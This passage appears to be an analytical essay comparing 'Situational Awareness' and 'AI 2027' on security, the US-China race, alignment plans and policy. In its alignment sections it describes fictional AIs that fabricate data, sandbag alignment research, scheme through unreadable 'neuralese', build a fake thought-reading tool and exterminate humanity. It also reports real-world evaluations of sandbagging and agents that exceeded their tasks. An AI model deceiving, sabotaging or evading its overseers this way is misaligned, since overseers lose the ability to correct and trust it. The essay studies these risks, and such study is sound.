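The security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), borrows a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Each level describes the kind of attacker a company can reliably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making low-priority attempts | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
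| 4 | State agencies in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Dean applies the scale separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. A company meets a level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it needs a 95 percent chance of limiting the loss to 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of insights from the past month.

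Weights are easier to guard than secrets because the file is huge and sits on known servers, so a company can limit how fast data leaves them. A secret may be a few lines of text that an employee can remember. Dean says the weights are about a million times larger, but his own figures, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes, give a ratio of two billion. He expected about 2,000 employees at the leading company to have broad access to its secrets in 2026, and 1 percent of them, or 20 people, to leak them to China. In his forecast, OpenBrain reaches security level 3 for weights in 2026 and level 4 after the theft, but doesn't reach level 5 for secrets until 2028. Most of the security professionals he polled thought level 5 would require government help.

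Stolen weights give a rival one finished model, which soon falls out of date, while stolen algorithmic secrets help it train the next one. Aschenbrenner therefore considered secrets the more urgent problem in 2024. A stolen GPT-4 would not have helped China much, but in *Situational Awareness* he writes that a stolen automated researcher would wipe out any American lead. Theft has a less drastic effect in *AI 2027*, where DeepCent gets Agent-2 but still works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of chips.

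### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Up to this point, AI 2027 is compatible with Situational Awareness and could illustrate its argument. OpenBrain's two-month lead is the situation Aschenbrenner warns about, and the company's leaders reason as he says they would.

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* disagree over whether a larger lead would change anything. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it, so it would have a reason to hurry even with a two-year lead over China. Aschenbrenner's answer is the merger, which removes the domestic competitors. But a merged project would still be run by people who believe that being second means permanent defeat. The White House in *AI 2027* holds that belief and prefers extending the lead to negotiating. Aschenbrenner also expects American progress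 to alert China, so a crash effort to build a lead could prompt China to start a rival effort.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, presents two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 it leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China could then gain the overall advantage by putting slightly weaker AI to use faster in its economy and military, and by selling it cheaply abroad.

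Anthropic shares Aschenbrenner's view that safety talks with China go best from a position of strength. Like *AI 2027*, it expects that in a close race companies will release models with less testing and governments will hesitate to regulate. But it proposes exporting American AI, controlling chips and acting against the copying of models, not a government AGI project, and it supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts now. It doesn't commit to slowing down if the United States gets the lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in these policies.

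### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

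Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can train toward them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

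All of these are far shorter than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought open models would still matter but would be a couple of years behind. He also thought American companies would be years ahead of China if they kept their secrets. That condition makes the second forecast hard to judge, because the small gap could mean that secrets leaked, as he feared, or that they were worth less than he thought. *AI 2027*'s forecast of a six-month gap in mid-2026 is much closer.

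Open-weight models are an imperfect measure of the race. Raschka points out that American companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. But Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private, which would make the lag shorter.

### Chips, electricity and state money

Aschenbrenner was right about China's advantage in electricity but, at least so far, wrong to expect power to matter more than chips. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's enormous power construction as a way to narrow the gap with the US. But Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes weaker chips than Nvidia and fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two shortfalls and find that Huawei will produce about 1/25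 as much computing power as Nvidia. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it a critical open question how many chips China could make, and his estimate of their cost did not answer it.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The data center can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware but has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

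Seventy-two percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *AI 2027* projects 70 percent for American companies and 10 percent for China in August 2027, so its projection of the hardware gap has held up well.

*AI 2027*'s picture of the Chinese state is more doubtful. By Anthropic's account, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, far less than the $320 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2025 alone. *AI 2027* also has Chinese AI developers begin to merge in mid-2026, but this was not apparent by the end of November, when Parekh (2026), in *AI*, was still writing about DeepSeek and six other Chinese developers as separate companies. However, the scenario gives the merger a year to complete, and its first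 step, a private exchange of research, would be hard for outsiders to see.

### Theft and copying

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than China's chips would suggest. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, American chips that China smuggles in or rents abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. It says Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese companies use distillation as a shortcut.

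Distillation requires no break-in, so much of the security that Aschenbrenner and Dean discuss would not stop it. But it works only on models that a company lets outsiders use. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, so theft is the only way to get it. If real companies also don't release the models they use for research, distillation will matter less and espionage more.

*Situational Awareness* cites as evidence of espionage the 2024 arrest of a Chinese national who had taken AI code from Google. The case involved stolen secrets rather than a finished model's weights. Aschenbrenner also forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Nobody outside the intelligence services can easily check this, because a person can memorize a secret and pass it on without leaving a trace.

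According to Parekh, Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time in November 2026. He expects the American lead to grow to nine months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same figure as an upper limit. If Anthropic is right that Chinese models have stayed close mainly because of these channels, the gap should widen during 2027. If it doesn't, Chinese research deserves more of the credit.

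### The accord and the talks

The American government has become more involved in AI, but much less than Aschenbrenner forecast. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

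Auditors are a much smaller step than a merged laboratory on a secure site. Events so far look more like *AI 2027*, where the President declines to nationalize OpenBrain in February 2027 and adds security requirements to its defense contract. However, Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, and he expected the merger to begin with nominally voluntary commitments.

The United States and China have also started to talk. A September summit led to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump announced agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the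 leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

None of this limits the training of more capable AI, so it doesn't test Aschenbrenner's claim that such a limit would collapse. It does count against his view that China would make a deal only once the United States had clearly won, since these talks began when Chinese models were a few months behind American ones. The talks have also gone further than the failed overtures in *AI 2027*.

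A treaty with real limits would need a way to catch cheating. *AI 2027* notes that large data centers are hard to miss, and Cottier and Bye's satellite study supports this, but satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. If better algorithms alone can drive an intelligence explosion, a country could break the treaty inside a declared data center, so inspectors would need access to the work being done there.

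## Alignment outcomes, policy advice and influence on the debate

A lead over China, or a treaty with it, would allow more time to make advanced AI safe. The time needed depends on how hard alignment is, and *Situational Awareness* is more optimistic about that than *AI 2027*.

### Aschenbrenner's plan

Before OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI smarter than themselves. He calls this an unsolved but solvable technical problem. When he wrote Situational Awareness, developers shaped a model's behavior largely by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the ones they rated well. That works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a language it invented, no human rater can tell whether the code contains a backdoor.

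Aschenbrenner's plan has two stages. Researchers first align AI that is only somewhat better than people, by combining several imperfect methods. For example, they can use AI assistants to check another AI's work, which is often easier than producing it, and they can look inside a model for signs of deception. The aligned systems then work out how to align their successors, in huge numbers and at high speed, so the automation that drives the intelligence explosion would also be used to make it safe.

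In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner worries about the pace of change. In less than a year, AI could go from familiar systems that reason in readable English to systems designed by other AIs, whose reasoning nobody can follow. He wants the leading project to be able to delay at the critical moment, perhaps by six months, and put much of its computing power into alignment. This plan works only if the first automated researchers are trustworthy, or if people notice in time that they are not.

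### How Agent-4 becomes misaligned

In *AI 2027*, the automated researchers are not trustworthy. OpenBrain writes a "Spec", a document of goals and rules, and trains its models to follow it. But Agent-4 spends most of its training on difficult tasks and little on honesty. Outside a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, the training process can't distinguish honest claims from ones that merely look honest, so it rewards both. Agent-4 ends up with strong drives to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the Spec's other rules as obstacles. The story compares it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must.

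OpenBrain's researchers run into the same problem earlier, with Agent-3. Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data. It does this less as training goes on, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. They have also lost their best way of finding out, because since March 2027 the models have done much of their thinking in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry more information than English but that people can't read. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human speed, and Agent-3, which monitors them, can't read their neuralese either.

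OpenBrain is already relying on Agent-4 to design the next model, Agent-5, so Agent-4 has no need to escape. It plans to align Agent-5 to itself instead of the Spec. Two findings point to its scheming, though each could have an innocent explanation. Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks with random noise added, which suggests that the undisturbed model was sabotaging them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say it is very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming at all, so the scenario is optimistic about detection.

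### Six votes to four

In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain's leaders. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two members switched sides, the vote would be 6–4 to slow down and reassess, as it is in the slowdown ending.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain does some quick retraining that removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then makes a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which passes every test and reports that the thoughts are harmless. China, three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President sees no reason to stop while America is winning. During 2028 both countries let AI run their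 military buildup and their new robot factories. The Chinese AI is also misaligned. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a single successor replaces them and inherits the goals of both. In mid-2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people, this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside alignment experts, and together they build Safer-1, which thinks in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, because its training is much the same, but researchers can read its plans. It speeds up research 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4. The team tries many training methods, reads what each one does to the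 model's thoughts, and produces an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is close to what Aschenbrenner recommends, since automated researchers help solve alignment during a delay of about three months. If alignment research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, three months at 20x equals five years of human work, and the six months Aschenbrenner suggests would equal ten. OpenBrain loses its lead during the delay. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act to move the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. Aschenbrenner wanted a merger like this before the crisis, so that the lead would already exist when a delay was needed.

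The good ending also depends on luck. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write one that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find a realistic way for the United States and China to allow that much time. In the published version, AIs write most of the safety case for Safer-4, the first superintelligence. Some researchers beg for more time to check it, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

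Successful alignment leaves open whose orders the AI follows. In the slowdown ending, it obeys the Oversight Committee, which by then has 10 to 20 members, half technology executives and half officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve changes to the Spec, and members can read one another's conversations with the AI. These rules protect the members from each other more than they protect the public. The public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that has secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. The 2028 election stays fair because enough committee members vote to give both parties equal access to the AI, partly because they fear a leak.

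Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome is not democratic. In a footnote they borrow C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for people who can shape all later generations as they please. The misaligned AIs have that power in the race ending, and the committee has it in the slowdown ending. The slowdown ending complicates Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, which he wanted partly so that no chief executive would have sole command of superintelligence. The committee has government members and a formal approval process, but it is still a small group that nobody outside can overrule.

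### Scenarios with other assumptions

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), the misaligned AI copies itself to computers beyond its developer's control, then sets off a war and a pandemic. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider such an escape possible but less likely, because someone would probably notice it eventually. Better network security could stop Clymer's AI, but it would do little against Agent-4, because OpenBrain gives Agent-4 its power.

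In Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* (2025), AI is mostly aligned with its owners' wishes, but ordinary people lose influence because governments and companies no longer need their work. The outcome resembles the concentration of power in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, though it comes about without a crisis or a committee vote.

The *AI 2027* team has also changed one of its assumptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* places two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, which the team thought fitted the industry better at the start of 2026. With rivals that close, a three-month delay would put OpenBrain behind both unless they slowed down too.

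### What METR found at Anthropic

In both forecasts, the serious danger comes from AI more capable than today's, so current models can provide only indirect tests of either forecast. One such test is how well a developer can show that its current models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 15, makes a layered argument that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it had. The report also considers the danger of "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, much as Agent-4 sabotages alignment research in *AI 2027*.

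METR published its assessment of this argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

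A low risk in July 2026 doesn't count against either forecast. METR's reason for it is more worrying, because models that are safe mainly because they are weak become less safe as they improve, perhaps soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, METR again found the risk of catastrophe low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The forecasts differ on whether further training would produce goals like Agent-4's and whether automated researchers could correct them, and METR's reviews can't settle either question.

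In July 2026, about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the agents knew that this was outside their assigned tasks, and they had earlier received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. This supports the claim in *AI 2027* that a misaligned model can pass such tests. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the plot, because the OpenAI agents acted conspicuously, whereas Agent-4 avoids dramatic moves and hides its sabotage inside its assigned work.

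### A lead or a treaty

*AI 2027* deliberately gives no advice. The AI Futures Project team published its advice in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, which describes a policy called Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, each can verify the other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo discussed the plan with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The extra decade would be used to solve alignment, spread the power of the technology widely and keep the changes reversible. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Life would still change very quickly under the plan, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work.

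Aschenbrenner's alternative to Plan A is the American project with a secure lead. The choice between them depends most on how long alignment takes. If six months of delay and a lot of automated research are enough, a ten-year treaty postpones enormous benefits for little gain in safety. If alignment takes several years, even the two-year lead he hopes for is too short. The two proposals also differ on when China would accept limits. Aschenbrenner thinks it would only after America had clearly won, while Plan A needs an agreement when both countries still have a chance of winning. He fears an authoritarian superpower most, while Plan A also aims to keep power from concentrating in a few hands on either side.

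The most serious problem with Aschenbrenner's plan is that its leaders may not know when to use their lead. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee has to make that decision from two ambiguous findings, and a more capable AI could hide even those. A longer lead gives a project more time to investigate, but doesn't guarantee that it can determine whether alignment is solved. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that developers are not close to being able to tell.

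Plan A's biggest difficulty is that better algorithms make cheating easier every year. In the past, they have cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a cluster 100,000 times smaller than the one needed in 2030 would be enough in 2040, and inspectors would have little hope of finding it. To prevent this, the treaty would have to slow research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

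In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose an agreement with legal bans on dangerous research and several ways of checking compliance. They believe it would work if countries adopted it now, but concede that progress in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it doesn't exist. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

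### Who influenced whom

The documented link from *Situational Awareness* to *AI 2027* is small. The story's January 2027 chapter, which mentions Chinese spies inside OpenBrain, links to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security at AI companies. The story doesn't name him or address his argument for a large lead. The timing also limits how much the essay could have influenced the story, because Lifland wrote the first draft with Kokotajlo's help in early 2024, some months before the essay came out. He told AXRP that many of the draft's features survived into the final version.

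The two works have much more in common than the citations indicate. Both describe automated AI research, Chinese espionage and a government that steps in late, and both use the phrase "strikingly plausible". Some of this probably comes from a shared background, since Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI and both works draw on the researcher Carl Shulman. Aschenbrenner thanks him for discussions, and *AI 2027* refers readers to an interview with him about robots and factories. The shared phrase could be an echo of *Situational Awareness*, but it could just as easily be a coincidence.

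Kokotajlo and colleagues invited disagreement and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Clymer's and Laine's stories both came out two months before *AI 2027*, so they are not replies to that invitation.

*AI 2027* reached far more people than a set of forecasts would have. Lifland thinks this is because it is a story, which feels more real than an abstract argument and which more people finish. Vice President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on co-author Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says the scenario became famous worldwide and credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

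The title was also memorable, which led to misunderstandings. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been only the most likely year. The *Guardian* still reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The team corrected this account later that month.

Since his essay came out, Aschenbrenner has been better known as an investor than as a writer on alignment. His fund managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The fund is a bet on the AI boom and gives little indication of whether he still expects alignment to be solvable in time.

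On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee at a hearing on rogue AI that dealt mostly with the Hugging Face attack. He gave about a 50 percent chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. He asked for much more openness from AI companies, pointing out that METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to use far less of their computing power for AI research, for example 10 percent instead of about half.

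In his spoken statement, Kokotajlo mentioned neither *AI 2027* nor Aschenbrenner, so the hearing is better evidence of his standing than of the scenario's effect on policy. His second request goes against Aschenbrenner's advice, because it would slow the American leaders in AI without requiring anything of China. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the senators were divided over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead.
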